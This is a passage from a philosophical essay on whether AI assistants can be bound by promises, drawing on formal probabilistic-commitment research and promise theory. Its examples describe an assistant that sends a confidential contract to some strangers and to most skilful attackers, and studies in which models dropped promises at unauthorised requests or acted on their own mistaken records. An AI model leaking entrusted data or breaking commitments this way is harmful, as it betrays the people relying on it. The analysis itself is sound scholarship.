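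The policy did not fix the opposite mistake, which is carrying out a promise after a valid release. When the employee herself cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B replied that it understood and then did what it had promised anyway in 69% of runs without the policy and 75% with it. GPT-6 Luna went ahead after 21% of valid cancellations without the policy and 49% with it. When Wei and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Luna a ledger for recording its promises and any changes to them, its share of fully correct responses rose from 49% with the policy alone to 83% with both. When models had the ledger but not the policy, they recorded cancellations by people without authority as genuine in 42% to 85% of runs, and then tended to act on what they had written.

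These colleagues were ordinary staff who spoke once and did not lie about who they were. The study therefore shows how easily a model abandons a promise when somebody asks it to, but provides little evidence about how it would respond to a determined attacker. Most episodes also ran only once, so we can't tell from the figures whether a second request would have worked where the first failed.

### Can an agent be too easily turned to be bound?

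A critic could argue that an agent was never bound by its promise if it drops the promise because a colleague told it to, or sends a secret file because a stranger flattered it. On this view, its words only described what it would do until somebody suggested otherwise.

The usual reply is that people who fall for fraud keep their standing to make agreements. A retired teacher who sends her savings to a man posing as her bank can still sign a lease the next day, and her landlord can hold her to it. According to slides for lawyers by the bar association VCBA (2026), a person can be subject to undue influence without lacking mental capacity. If somebody pressures her into changing her will, the change is ineffective even if her mind is sound. The law can likewise undo what a fraudster achieved without declaring the victim incompetent.

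The reply about fraud victims is a good one for a model that gives way occasionally. It is weaker when almost any stranger can make the model break its word whenever he likes, and the law about people changes at a similar point. Under section 39 of the California Civil Code, courts presume that someone is of unsound mind, for the purpose of cancelling her contracts, if she is "substantially unable" to manage her money or to resist fraud or undue influence. The other side can rebut this presumption, and isolated incidents of carelessness are not enough to prove the inability. Section 1801 of the California Probate Code (2024) uses the same test for appointing someone to manage her finances and requires clear and convincing evidence. These rules protect the vulnerable person, whereas releasing the assistant from its promise would leave the employee worse off, but they show that the reply has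 a limit even for people.

A model can reach that limit more easily than a person. The retired teacher will probably be more careful after the first fraud, and her bank may warn her. If an assistant starts every conversation in the same state, a stranger can try again with the same chance of success. If his email works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, he has a 90% chance of getting the file within twenty-two attempts. He can also pass the email on to others, who need no skill to use it.

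The assistant's average keep rate may hide all this. Suppose that it withholds the file from 98% of ordinary strangers but, as in the earlier invented example, from only 4.7% of those who mount a skilful attack. If one stranger in a thousand does so, its overall rate is

0.999 × 0.98 + 0.001 × 0.047 ≈ 0.979

or 97.9%, almost the same as before. Yet the one in a thousand is likely to be the competitor the employee was worried about, and against him the assistant does worse than Ron did at moving his arm. If the attack works like the drugged coffee, the assistant had no obligation it could have met in that conversation.

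The critic is then right about a promise to keep the contract from anyone, however determined, but the assistant can keep a promise to withhold it from people who simply ask. Which promises the assistant can keep also depends on the firm. If its email system holds every attachment until the employee approves it, the stranger won't get the file just by persuading the assistant.

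## What does it mean to commit to a policy rather than to an act?

Suppose the law firm's assistant had told the employee that it would turn away at least 95% of the strangers who asked for her contract. It turns away 98%, so it has done what it said, even in the two runs out of a hundred where it sends the file. On the policy-level reading, we should understand all of a model's commitments this way. The model commits to a policy, and a single act counts only as something the policy produces.

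If this is right, the argument from unreliability fails at premise (3), that a model does not reliably do what it promised. The assistant follows the same policy on every random draw, even though it doesn't decline on every one. So if it promised to follow that policy, it reliably does what it promised.

### Justifying a plan and justifying an act

In "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an act within it. A judge sends a man to prison because the man robbed a bank, but we have prisons because of the good they do in future. Rawls thought promising works similarly. The practice is useful because it stops people who have made a promise from deciding again, when the time comes, what would be best to do. Someone who breaks his word because he calculates that this would do slightly more good is like a baseball batter who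 knows he is out after three strikes and asks for a fourth because it would be best on the whole.

Rawls shows that we can judge a rule and an act by different standards, but this supports the policy-level reading less than it may seem to, because the rule of promising requires the promisor to keep every promise, not just most of them.

The theory of resolute choice suits the reading better because it evaluates one agent's plan as a whole. David Hume imagined two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Suppose help with the harvest is worth £100 to the farmer who gets it and costs £40 to give, so both gain £60 if each helps the other. The farmer whose corn is ripe asks for help today and promises to return it tomorrow. But tomorrow he will have his harvest, and staying at home will save him £40. His neighbour foresees this and refuses, so neither gains anything.

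David Gauthier argued in the 1980s and 1990s that the farmer should compare whole courses of action. Getting help and returning it leaves him £60 better off than getting none, so he has reason to adopt that plan and then to carry it out. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), called an agent resolute if he sticks to a plan even when he would prefer something else if he were choosing from scratch.

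Critics such as Derek Parfit answered that making yourself disposed to act irrationally can benefit you, but that the act is still irrational when you do it. Whoever is right about people, a model with fixed weights and a fixed temperature differs somewhat from the farmer, because it does not choose a new policy later. The policy other people gave it already settles how likely it is to give in to each temptation. Gauthier also needed the neighbour to have some way to tell what the farmer was disposed to do, since a disposition to return favours brings no benefit if nobody can detect it. Engineers who can run a saved conversation a hundred times are better able to detect a model's disposition than the neighbour is to detect the farmer's.

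Still, the resolute farmer turns up to help. Gauthier and McClennen give reasons for choosing a plan as a whole, but an agent who carries out the plan does everything it requires. A policy that fails one time in fifty needs a different kind of promise, one that allows for the failures.

### A promise with a probability in it

Computer scientists who study cooperation between programs have defined such a promise. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, write a probabilistic commitment as a triple ⟨Φ, T, p⟩. If the agent knows what kind of environment it is in, the commitment requires it to follow a policy π such that

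Pr_π(S_T ∈ Φ | S_0 = s_0) ≥ p

The symbols have these meanings:

- s_0 is the state of the world when the agent starts, and S_0 = s_0 means that we calculate the probability from there.
- T is the deadline, and S_T is the state of the world at the deadline, which may depend on chance.
- Φ is the set of states that count as success.
- Pr_π is the probability of an event if the agent follows π.
- p is the probability that the agent promised.

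In words, the agent must act in a way that gives at least the promised chance of success by the deadline.

Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a robot that can open a gate by flicking a switch. The switch works 70% of the time, so the robot cannot guarantee that the gate will open. Allowing a second try raises the chance to 91%, and allowing a third raises it to 97.3% (1 − 0.3³). If the robot has promised to open the gate with at least 95% probability, it must be prepared to try three times.

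Suppose the robot tries three times and the gate stays shut. Durfee and Singh hold that it has honoured its commitment, because it made the decisions it had promised to make. A robot that planned to try only once does exactly the same thing as the first robot when the first try works. But by the same standard, it has broken its commitment even though the gate is open, because its policy had a 70% chance of success when it owed 95%.

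This standard excuses bad luck but not a change of mind. In the example, a crowd might gather around the switch and make it unpleasant for the robot to stay. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this between one try and the next, and the robot plans to leave if it happens. Its chance of opening the gate in up to three tries falls from 97.3% to about 94.0%. The robot is permitted to follow this plan if it promised 90%, but not if it promised 95%, however unpleasant the crowd is.

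The robot also may not switch freely between plans that are each good enough. Suppose it has six time steps and can either try the switch during the first three and do its own work during the last three, or do the reverse. Both plans give it a 97.3% chance of success. But if it starts with its own work and changes to the other plan halfway through, it spends all six steps on its own work and never tries the switch. Durfee and Singh (2016), in *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments*, therefore rule out joining the first half of one acceptable policy to the second half of another unless the result is also acceptable. Their agent may adapt as it learns more, but like McClennen's, it has to remember what it set out to do.

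For Durfee and Singh, an agent must choose a policy that meets the probability in the triple. They note that earlier research treated such probabilities as predictions of whatever an agent had already decided to do. If an agent promised 95% and finds that its true rate is 90%, it must change its policy, whereas a forecaster would correct the number. The number is still useful for planning. In one of Durfee and Singh's examples, a person who can count on a program to finish an analysis within two minutes with 95% probability gets ready to use it. If the program instead promises the analysis within one minute with 50% probability, she starts doing the work herself as a precaution.

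This kind of commitment also fits "ought implies can." *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2021) explains that every deadline has a highest probability that the agent can achieve, and that a commitment is feasible only up to that probability. If the robot has time for only two tries, it can commit to 90% but not to 95%. Likewise, the assistant, which declines 98% of requests, can commit to declining 95% of them.

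But the assistant told the employee that it would *never* share the contract. Taken literally, this means p is 1, so the assistant's policy fell short before any stranger had written, and the assistant would have been in breach even in the ninety-eight runs where it declined. A supporter of the policy-level reading has to say either that the promise was impossible to keep, and so did not bind the assistant, or that "never" was an ordinary exaggeration for a very high probability. The second answer is awkward if the employee took "never" literally, because she may have handed over the contract for that reason.

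Durfee and Singh defend their standard by pointing out that agents control their actions but not the outcomes. That is a good reason to excuse the robot when the switch fails, but a weaker reason to excuse the assistant, because sending the file is the assistant's own action. The definition still covers the assistant, since it allows policies that choose at random. Zhang and colleagues show that a random policy can be the best one even when nothing in the agent's surroundings is random. But an agent that has promised 95% is then free to use the remaining 5% as it likes, and the employee may well think it owes her more.

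### Surgeons, servers and resistors

Durfee and Singh compare their agents to doctors. A doctor who follows the proper standards of care has done what she undertook to do, even if the patient doesn't recover. The UNIDROIT principles for international contracts similarly distinguish a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts, which requires the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. A haulier who agrees to deliver a piano normally owes the result, whereas a barrister who agrees to defend you owes her best efforts, not an acquittal. Which duty a contract creates depends on, among other things, its wording, its price and the risk normally involved in achieving the result.

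In the English case of Thake v Maurice (1986), a surgeon described a vasectomy as irreversible, but it reversed naturally and the patient's wife became pregnant. The Court of Appeal held that he had not guaranteed the result, because a reasonable person knows that medicine is uncertain, but it found him negligent for failing to warn the couple of the small risk. The case suggests that a model that commits only to a good policy may still owe the promisee a warning about how often that policy fails.

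A best-efforts duty requires what a reasonable person would do and rarely includes a number, whereas a probabilistic commitment sets a required chance of success but no level of effort. The robot with a 95% commitment has no duty to try a fourth time, even if this would be easy, because three tries are enough to reach 95%.

Technical promises have long included numbers. *A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) gives two examples of promises that someone makes on an object's behalf: that a server will be available 99.9999% of the time, and that an electrical resistor is 500 ohms "to within a tolerance of 5%". Both numbers resemble the p in a probabilistic commitment, but neither means the same thing. The resistor's tolerance widens the range of results that count as success, so every such resistor should measure between 475 and 525 ohms, and the 5% doesn't allow one resistor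 in twenty to be useless.

The server's percentage covers a period of time, so 99.9999% availability over a year allows about 32 seconds of interruption. If the server is down for an hour that year, its operator has broken the promise, no matter how careful the operator was or how unlikely the failure was. A promised percentage can therefore be an ordinary promise of a result, namely a measured rate. The customer can check this rate, unlike an underlying probability.

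### Ten failures in a hundred

Suppose a model commits to keeping its word with a probability of 95%, and an office records whether it keeps its next hundred promises. The model keeps ninety. If it committed to keeping at least ninety-five of the hundred, it has broken its commitment. But if it committed to following a policy with a 95% keep rate, the office can't be sure whether the model broke that commitment.

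With a true rate of 95%, one would expect five failures. If the promises are independent, the chance of ten or more is

Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100−k) ≈ 0.028

where the sum runs from k = 10 to k = 100 and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k promises fail. A model that honours its commitment will therefore have a record this bad about 2.8% of the time.

It would be a mistake to conclude that there is only a 2.8% chance that the model honoured its commitment. That chance also depends on what the office had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose that experience with similar models made it 90% confident that the true rate was 95%, and that the only alternative was a rate of 90%. Exactly ten failures in a hundred are about 7.9 times as likely at the lower rate. Bayes' rule, which combines the earlier confidence with the new evidence, then gives

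0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 7.9) ≈ 0.53

so it is still slightly more likely than not that the model did what it committed to. The table shows how this changes with the length of the record.

| Record | How many times likelier at a 90% rate than at a 95% rate | Confidence that the rate is 95% (90% beforehand) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 promise, broken | 2 | 82% |
| 100 promises, 10 broken | 7.9 | 53% |
| 200 promises, 20 broken | 62 | 13% |

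The first row describes someone like the employee, who received one promise and saw the model break it. She can lower her confidence only from 90% to 82%. If the alternative were a model that keeps only half its promises, her confidence would fall to about 47%, because such a model is ten times as likely to break a promise as one that keeps 95%. A single broken promise is thus some evidence that a model keeps far fewer promises than it claimed, but very weak evidence that it keeps slightly fewer.

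She knows for certain that the model sent her contract to a stranger, but if it committed to a policy rather than to an act, she has almost no idea whether it broke its commitment to her. Durfee and Singh recognise this difficulty. They note that when a patient sues a doctor, an independent expert often reviews the doctor's decisions one by one, and they suggest that some organisation might similarly examine and certify how an agent makes decisions.

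The firm's engineers can test a language model more directly than anyone can test a doctor, by running the saved conversation a thousand times. They should see about 50 failures if the model's success rate is 95% and about 100 if it is 90%, and chance will hardly ever hide a difference that large. The employee probably can't run this test herself, so she depends on the firm to run it and tell her the result. The test also measures the rate only for that one conversation.

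### Ninety-five per cent of which requests?

A model's keep rate depends on who is asking and how. In the earlier example, the assistant withheld the file from only 4.7% of skilful attackers, but its overall rate was 97.9% because only one stranger in a thousand was an attacker. The overall rate falls to 88.7% if one stranger in ten is an attacker, and to 51.4% if half are. The assistant can keep a commitment to 95% as long as attacks make up no more than about 3% of requests. But it doesn't control that share, and a hostile user who sends a hundred requests can make it whatever he wants. The objection is therefore that a promise of 95% doesn't yet mean anything.

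Researchers who verify the behaviour of computer systems face the same problem whenever a system involves both chance and somebody's open choices. In an example from *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019), Alice has $10 and can invest it with Bob, who turns their combined $15 into $40 and either gives her half or keeps everything. The probability that Alice ends up with $20 is undefined until we know how both of them choose. If Bob always shares, it is 0.9 when she invests 90% of the time and 0.3 when she invests 30% of the time. If Bob keeps the money, it is 0. The standard procedure is to fix a rule for making the open choices, which specialists call an "adversary" whether or not it is hostile, and calculate the probability under that rule. Researchers can then ask what holds under every such rule.

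Zhang and colleagues' full definition of a commitment, in their 2017 paper, does something similar. The agent knows that it is in one of K possible environments but not which one, and it must satisfy

Pr_π(S_T ∈ Φ | S_0 = s_0; k) ≥ p for every k

where k labels the environment. An agent that satisfies this keeps its commitment even if an enemy chooses the environment from the list. The price is that the worst environment sets the limit. If the list contains ordinary requests and skilful attacks, the assistant can promise at most 4.7%, which is useless to the employee. An earlier version of the definition averages over the environments according to how likely each one is, and would allow the assistant to promise 97.9% if one request in a thousand is an attack. As before, the average hides how badly the assistant does against attackers. Even the worst-case version needs a list of environments,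 and nobody can list every email that an attacker might write.

A commitment can state its conditions. The formal definition that Tang and colleagues use already includes a condition and a time window. The assistant could promise that, for the next month, it will refuse at least 95% of the people who ask for the contract without trying to trick it. This excludes attackers from the calculation and gives the promise a definite meaning again, provided that the remaining requests are of a familiar kind.

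But conditions can also make a promise worthless. Durfee and Singh mention an agent that commits to doing its part unless a better goal comes up in the meantime. An assistant promises very little if it promises to keep a secret unless someone talks it into revealing it.

Another difficulty is that not everyone can check whether the conditions hold. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues explain that agents use probabilities partly for this reason. A customer can't monitor a factory's suppliers, for instance, so the factory sums up the risks in one number. But that number was supposed to replace the conditions, and we now need them to give it a meaning. The promiser can avoid this problem by stating only conditions that the promisee can check and letting the probability cover the rest. "Unless the email is manipulative" is a poor condition, because the assistant could describe almost any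 email that way after a leak. "For requests from addresses inside the firm" is much better. The employee can see that a competitor's email falls outside it, and she can ask the firm to block such emails or keep the contract to herself.

Even a promise with clear conditions may leave out something the employee needs. *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2023) compares promises to bring something about with promises to keep something as it is. If the assistant promises a 90% probability of delivering a translation by Friday, the employee can plan as though it won't arrive before then. Zhang, Durfee and Singh prove that planning this cautiously limits how much worse she can do than if she had known exactly how the assistant would behave.

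A promise of secrecy is different. Suppose the assistant promises a 95% probability that the contract will still be private on Friday. The 5% risk could fall almost entirely on Monday, before she has begun to negotiate, or on Thursday night, when she is about to sign, and each possibility calls for different precautions. Zhang and colleagues prove that no such limit on her loss is possible for promises of this kind. They suggest adding selected details to the promise, which leaves the promisor less freedom. For example, the assistant could give the probability that the contract will still be private at the end of each day.

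## Is the promisee owed the act, or only the policy?

Suppose a hundred employees each give the law firm's assistant a document, and it promises each of them to keep the document private. A different stranger then asks for each document. The assistant refuses ninety-eight of the strangers and sends the other two the documents they asked for. On the policy-level reading, it has kept all hundred promises, because it followed the same policy every time. The two employees whose documents leaked will probably disagree, because it promised each of them that her own document would stay private.

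### Who has a claim to a policy?

Promises are owed to particular people. If a man promised his mother he would water her flowers and didn't, only she can forgive him, as Passi notes in *Promising by Normative Assurance* (2023). This is a well-known problem for theories on which breaking a promise is wrong because it abuses a useful social practice, since abusing the practice would seem to wrong everyone who benefits from it.

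The policy-level reading has a similar difficulty. If the assistant promised a 95% policy and follows a 90% one, it breaks its promise to all hundred employees, even those whose documents are safe. If it follows a 98% policy, it wrongs nobody, including the two employees whose documents leaked.

A supporter can reply that a policy may be owed to many people separately. In the formal theory, Zhang and colleagues describe a probabilistic commitment as a promise from a provider to a recipient. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) defines a policy as a set of promises, each with one or more promisees. Ronquist similarly argues, in *Conventionalism and the wrong of promise breaking*, that a theory based on social practice can explain why the promisee is the one wronged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace use the practice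 to explain the obligation and the promisee's expectations to explain whom a breach wrongs.

Whether each employee has her own claim matters in practice. An assistant could keep ninety-eight promises in a hundred by always protecting the partners' documents and always giving away those of two junior clerks. It would meet an overall target of 95%, but the clerks' documents would have no protection. The supporter should therefore say that each employee is owed at least a 95% chance that her own document stays private.

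The assistant's commitment seems to be owed to the employee, because she can release the assistant from it if she decides to publish her contract. In this respect the policy seems to differ from an oath as Kyle Fruh understands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that oaths bind people without being owed to anyone.

### Unlucky, wronged or misled

Whether the two employees have a complaint depends on what the assistant told them. If it said that there was a 95% chance of secrecy and that it was promising nothing more, and they accepted, they knowingly took a risk and were unlucky.

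But the assistant said that it would keep their documents private. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, argues that a promise, unlike a prediction, creates an obligation that reaches "all the way to the act". Suppose you are hiring a bus to take people to a demonstration, and a friend predicts that she will come. She must not mislead you, must have reasonable grounds for her prediction, and must warn you if it turns out to be wrong. If she promises to come, a warning isn't enough and she has to come. Her promise gives you the decision about whether she comes, and you would not have that decision if she could change her mind and send a warning or compensation instead.

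A policy-level commitment requires more than a prediction does, because the assistant has to follow the policy. But it entitles the employee only to a favourable probability that her document goes out, not to the act itself, and a random draw determines whether the document goes out.

The supporter might appeal to T. M. Scanlon, who explains promises by the assurance they give. On his view, roughly, you have to do something if you deliberately led somebody to expect it, knowing she wanted that assurance, and you both understood this. Employees who know the assistant's record expect only a 98% chance of secrecy, so perhaps they are owed only that.

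Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, uses one of Scanlon's cases against him. Pal borrows money and sincerely promises to repay it, but Lender has lent him money before and doesn't expect him to repay. Scanlon thinks Pal should repay out of gratitude, since he didn't lead Lender to expect repayment. Shiffrin answers that he should repay because he promised. This seems right, and it counts against the supporter's view. If Pal repays one loan in five and Lender lends him £100, Pal owes him £100, not a one-in-five chance of getting it.

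Passi explains such cases by what he calls normative assurance. The promisor leads the promisee to believe that he will wrong her if he doesn't do the act, and she accepts this. She can believe this without believing that he will do the act, so an employee who knows about the 2% can still accept a promise of secrecy. If the commitment were only to a policy, she would instead be led to believe that a leak might not wrong her.

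The supporter could also claim that the assistant meant to promise only a policy, and that the employees misunderstood. Owens holds that people take on a promissory obligation only if they intend to. In his example, a man goes through a wedding with one woman, believing it is a rehearsal for his wedding to another, and surely has no obligation to give up the other woman. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah held that a promise is valid if others can reasonably take the promisor's behavior as binding him, which would mean that the assistant promised the act. On Owens's view it may not have, but the employees could complain that somebody had misled them. If the firm knew how its staff would understand the assistant's words, it can hardly claim to be as innocent as the bridegroom.

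A promisee can be owed an act even when nobody is at fault for its absence. One might doubt that an unlucky draw can wrong anybody, even if the assistant promised the act. *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) holds that someone who breaks a promise treats the promisee as having no valid claim, and a random slip hardly expresses that attitude. But in *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind imagine that Norah promised to return Oscar's book by Saturday, and somebody took it on a mountain trip and gave it back to her on Sunday. The delay isn't Norah's fault, but she must still hand the book over. That duty is easier to explain if she owed him the book than if she owed him only a sensible policy for returning books, because she may have followed that policy perfectly.

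### A yellow coat instead of a red jacket

A promisor can sometimes do something other than what he said and still keep his promise. Riedener and Schwind give the example of Eve, who promises Joel to wear her red jacket so that he can find her in a crowd. She can usually wear her yellow coat instead, which is just as easy to spot, if she tells him in time. They explain this by the "point" of a promise, which is the reason the promisor communicates for doing the act, where that reason concerns the promisee's own sake. The promisor must either do the act in a way that serves the point or do something else that definitely serves it at least as well.

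"Definitely" rules out many substitutes. Suppose Alice promises to meet Brandon at the pub because he has had a bad week. A set of Led Zeppelin records might cheer him up just as much, but he could reasonably prefer her company, so sending the records would not keep her promise.

This would help the policy-level reading if following a good policy were like wearing the yellow coat, and for some promises it may be. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to sort 2,000 old enquiries by topic so that her staff can find them faster, and it misfiles 40. Sorting the pile with a few mistakes is still a way of sorting it, and it serves her purpose. But sending a contract to two out of every hundred strangers is not a way of keeping it secret. The employee can reasonably prefer a contract that is private to one that had a 98% chance of staying private.

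Riedener and Schwind do help the supporter with the word "never". Taken literally, it seemed to require a probability of 1, which the assistant cannot reach. They argue that even an impossible promise can bind the promisor to something close to it. If you promise to photograph "the present king of France" and the point is to capture French power, you may have to photograph the president. Similarly, an assistant that can't guarantee secrecy would owe the employee the policy that best protects her contract. This could require a success rate much higher than 95%. If a simple precaution would raise the rate from 98% to 99.8%, the assistant has to take it. But the original promise may not have been impossible, because the assistant can turn away each stranger who writes, even though it can't guarantee that it will.

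There is also a dispute about whether the point has this much authority. Owens thinks the promisee may insist on the promised act for any reason, good or bad. On his view, Eve would presumably need Joel's permission to change her coat. A model can avoid the dispute by asking the promisee before it substitutes anything, which usually takes one message.

### Can a model choose its policy?

The other main objection is that "ought implies can" applies to policies too. Durfee and Singh's robot at least chooses its actions, whereas in a language model the random draw helps determine the action.

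The formal definition that Zhang and colleagues use allows random choices, but people who randomise normally have a reason. A tax office might audit 5% of returns at random to encourage honesty among taxpayers who can't tell whether theirs will be checked. The firm gains nothing when the assistant sends confidential files to 2% of strangers, and calling these leaks part of the assistant's policy doesn't make them more acceptable.

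The theory also assumes that the agent has several policies to choose from. Zhang, Durfee and colleagues, for instance, ask how an agent may change its policy as it learns more about its own rewards while remaining faithful to a commitment. If Π is the set of policies an agent can follow, then those that satisfy a commitment with probability p are

Π_c = {π ∈ Π : Pr_π(success) ≥ p}

Durfee and Singh call a commitment infeasible when Π_c is empty. A model with fixed weights and a fixed temperature seems to have only one policy, π₀. If π₀ is good enough, the model will follow it whether or not it has committed itself. If π₀ falls short, Π_c is empty and, by "ought implies can", the model has no obligation. Either way, the commitment doesn't change what the model does.

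This argument leaves out that a model writes part of its own context. A woman who always does whatever is written in her diary for that day can change what she does on Friday by writing in the diary on Monday, even though her rule never changes. Likewise, training fixes how a model responds to each possible text, but it doesn't fix which texts will be in the model's context for the rest of the month. The assistant might use this in at least three ways to become more likely to keep its promise.

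**Instructions to itself.** The assistant could write a note telling itself to check its promises before it sends any attachment. Suppose that the note, while it remains in the context, raises its keep rate from 98% to 99.8%. Its chance of getting through fifty independent requests without a leak rises from 36% to about 90%. The assistant might also fail to write the note. If it writes one nine times out of ten, the chance is

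0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.36 ≈ 0.85

or 85%, which is still a great improvement.

These numbers are invented. Experiments suggest that the effect of such a text depends on the model. The text Kang and colleagues added measurably helped only one of their three models. The ledger in Wei and colleagues' study is closer to a note a model writes for itself. It helped GPT-6 Luna when used with a written policy, but models without the policy often acted on their own mistaken entries.

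**Tool calls that secure the result in advance.** If the assistant can move the contract to a folder that its email program can't open, it needs to get this right only once. Suppose it does so immediately in 98% of cases and otherwise carries on as before. The chance of no leak in fifty requests is then

0.98 + 0.02 × 0.36 ≈ 0.99

An assistant that sets a reminder as soon as it promises one does much the same thing. This method works only if the assistant has a suitable tool and the firm's permission to use it. It works better if only the employee can move the file back, because otherwise a stranger could persuade the assistant to move it. Many promises don't allow this method, because the assistant can't do what it promised right away. For example, it can't answer today the questions it has promised to answer patiently for a client next week.

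While it holds the contract, the assistant could refuse to send any attachment outside the firm. Each refusal is also a sampled output, so the assistant may fail at this too. Refusing everything helps only if the broad rule is easier to follow than the narrow one. It may well be easier here, since the assistant no longer has to judge whether a stranger really is the employee's lawyer. But colleagues who need to send documents to clients would have to do it themselves, and the assistant may owe them something as well.

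### Inherited character

One can object that training also fixed how likely the assistant is to write the note or move the file, so these methods don't give it real control. The same could be said of people. Suppose a woman inherited her father's forgetfulness and learned from her mother to make lists, and chose neither trait. If she promises to collect your prescription, has a pen in her hand and doesn't bother to write it down, we don't accept her upbringing as an excuse, because she could have made up for her forgetfulness by using her habit of making lists. Nobody would have obligations if people first had to choose their characters from scratch.

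The model compares less well with an unreliable person when we ask whether it can improve. Shiffrin argues that people with a bad record must still be able to make binding promises, partly because they could not otherwise practise keeping their word and become more faithful. A person who keeps small promises for a year may find larger ones easier. Keeping small promises does not by itself have this effect on a model with fixed weights.

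It is also harder for a model to keep a policy than to adopt one. The firm can replace the model, raise its temperature or delete its note, whereas nobody can give the forgetful woman a new character overnight. An assistant can therefore take steps now to keep a contract private for a year, but it can't ensure that those steps will still be in place in six months. If the employee needs that assurance, she has to get it from the firm.

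### Owing the act and a decent policy

The babysitter who goes to the pub and returns to find the child still asleep has done something wrong. The employee also has a complaint if the assistant promised secrecy but would have sent her contract to four in ten strangers who asked, even if none ever did. A promise to do something therefore seems to include a duty to follow a policy that makes doing it likely enough. The policy-level reading is most useful here, because if the parties have agreed on a rate and on the kinds of request it covers, the duty is definite and the firm's engineers can test for a breach before any document leaks.

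But the assistant has a duty to follow a good policy as well as a duty to keep the contract private. It can be bound by the second duty because it can decline when an ordinary stranger asks for the contract, and it usually does. It has less direct control over its own policy, because it has to work through notes, tools and refusals. "Ought implies can" is therefore a poor reason for saying that the assistant owes the policy instead of the act.

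If the parties have not named a rate, the purpose of the promise gives some guidance but doesn't supply a number. A merger contract, for example, calls for more precautions than a lunch menu. If they have explicitly agreed on 95% and nothing more, an employee whose contract leaks under a 98% policy has no claim against the assistant for breach, however large her losses. She would need to ask for that protection separately, for instance by having the firm promise to cover her losses.

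## Should an agent make a promise that it might well break?

An assistant could avoid breaking promises by never making any, but then it would be of little use to anyone who has to plan ahead. Suppose an assistant keeps about seven in ten of its promises, and someone asks it for another. Should it agree? Philosophers have argued about a similar question for people since the 1970s. They disagree about whether what you ought to do now depends on what you *would* do later or only on what you *could* do.

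### Accepting an invitation

Your ex-partner invites you to a wedding. The best thing you can do is accept and be pleasant, and the second-best is to decline. But if you accept, you will freely decide to get drunk and ruin the day for everybody, which is the worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) takes this example from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman and discusses whether you should accept.

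A better-known example, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1986, concerns Professor Procrastinate. An editor asks him to review a book, and nobody could do it better. If he accepts, however, he will keep putting the review off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find somebody else, who will write a decent one.

According to actualism, an agent ought to do whatever would in fact lead to the best outcome. If Procrastinate accepted the invitation, there would be no review, so he ought to decline. According to possibilism, an agent ought to do whatever is part of the best series of acts he can perform over the rest of his life. The best series open to Procrastinate includes accepting and writing the review, so he ought to accept.

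Both sides agree that Procrastinate can accept and then write the review, so "ought implies can" doesn't settle the dispute. They disagree about whether he should treat his future laziness as a fixed fact to plan around.

One argument for possibilism relies on the plausible rule that if you ought to do two things, you ought to do each of them. If you ought to write a cheque and post it, for example, you ought to write the cheque. Likewise, if Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, he ought to accept. Possibilists also object that actualism allows people to escape duties through their own faults. For actualists, a diligent colleague would have a duty to take on the review, but Procrastinate has none because he is lazy. In a more extreme case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderer will kill ten people later unless he kills one now. He could kill nobody, but he wouldn't,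 so actualism implies that he ought to kill one person now.

Actualists reply that possibilism can require people to do what will end in disaster. Suppose Procrastinate must decide whether to agree to help a student with a job application, and the student will commit suicide if Procrastinate agrees and then does nothing. Possibilism still implies that he ought to agree, even though any friend who knew him would advise him to decline.

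Possibilists answer that Procrastinate also has a conditional duty to decline *if* he isn't going to do the work. As for the friend, Fred Feldman argues that good moral advice can be false. If hundreds of lives depend on a child's turning right, and he always does the opposite of what he is told, you should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. This explains what the friend should say, but it helps Procrastinate less, because he has to answer the invitation himself and can't do so by misleading himself.

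Possibilism can also be too lenient. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson imagine Andy, who ought to give his spare money to charity tomorrow. He will donate only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. If he plays video games instead, he will spend the money on more games. But he could play tonight and still donate tomorrow, so possibilism permits him to play. Similarly, if an assistant could meet a deadline without a reminder but usually doesn't, possibilism permits it not to set one, whereas actualism requires it to.

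Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, hold that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, but also that he ought not to accept. He can't do both, but they point out that he can still avoid breaking any duty. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that accepting leads to no review, so he would have had no duty to decline.

### What an agent can secure now

Intermediate views are meant to combine the strengths of both sides. According to securitism, which Douglas Portmore defended in 2011, an agent's options are the courses of action that he can bring about by what he intends and thinks now. Even if Procrastinate sincerely resolves today to write the review, he will put it off when the book arrives. Nothing he can do today would get it written, so he ought to decline.

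Portmore develops a related view in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, where he compares Procrastinate with Professor Malice. Malice is also the ideal reviewer, and he always does what he intends to do. But he hates the author, so if he accepts, he will do so intending to write an unfair review. Portmore assigns a value of 100 to accepting and writing a fair review, 75 to declining, and −100 to accepting without writing a fair review. Malice ought to accept and write a fair review, because he only has to intend to, and predicting his own spite doesn't excuse him.

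The same distinction applies to the wedding guest. If a firm decision now would keep you sober, you ought to accept and make that decision. If you will drink too much whatever you decide now, you should decline.

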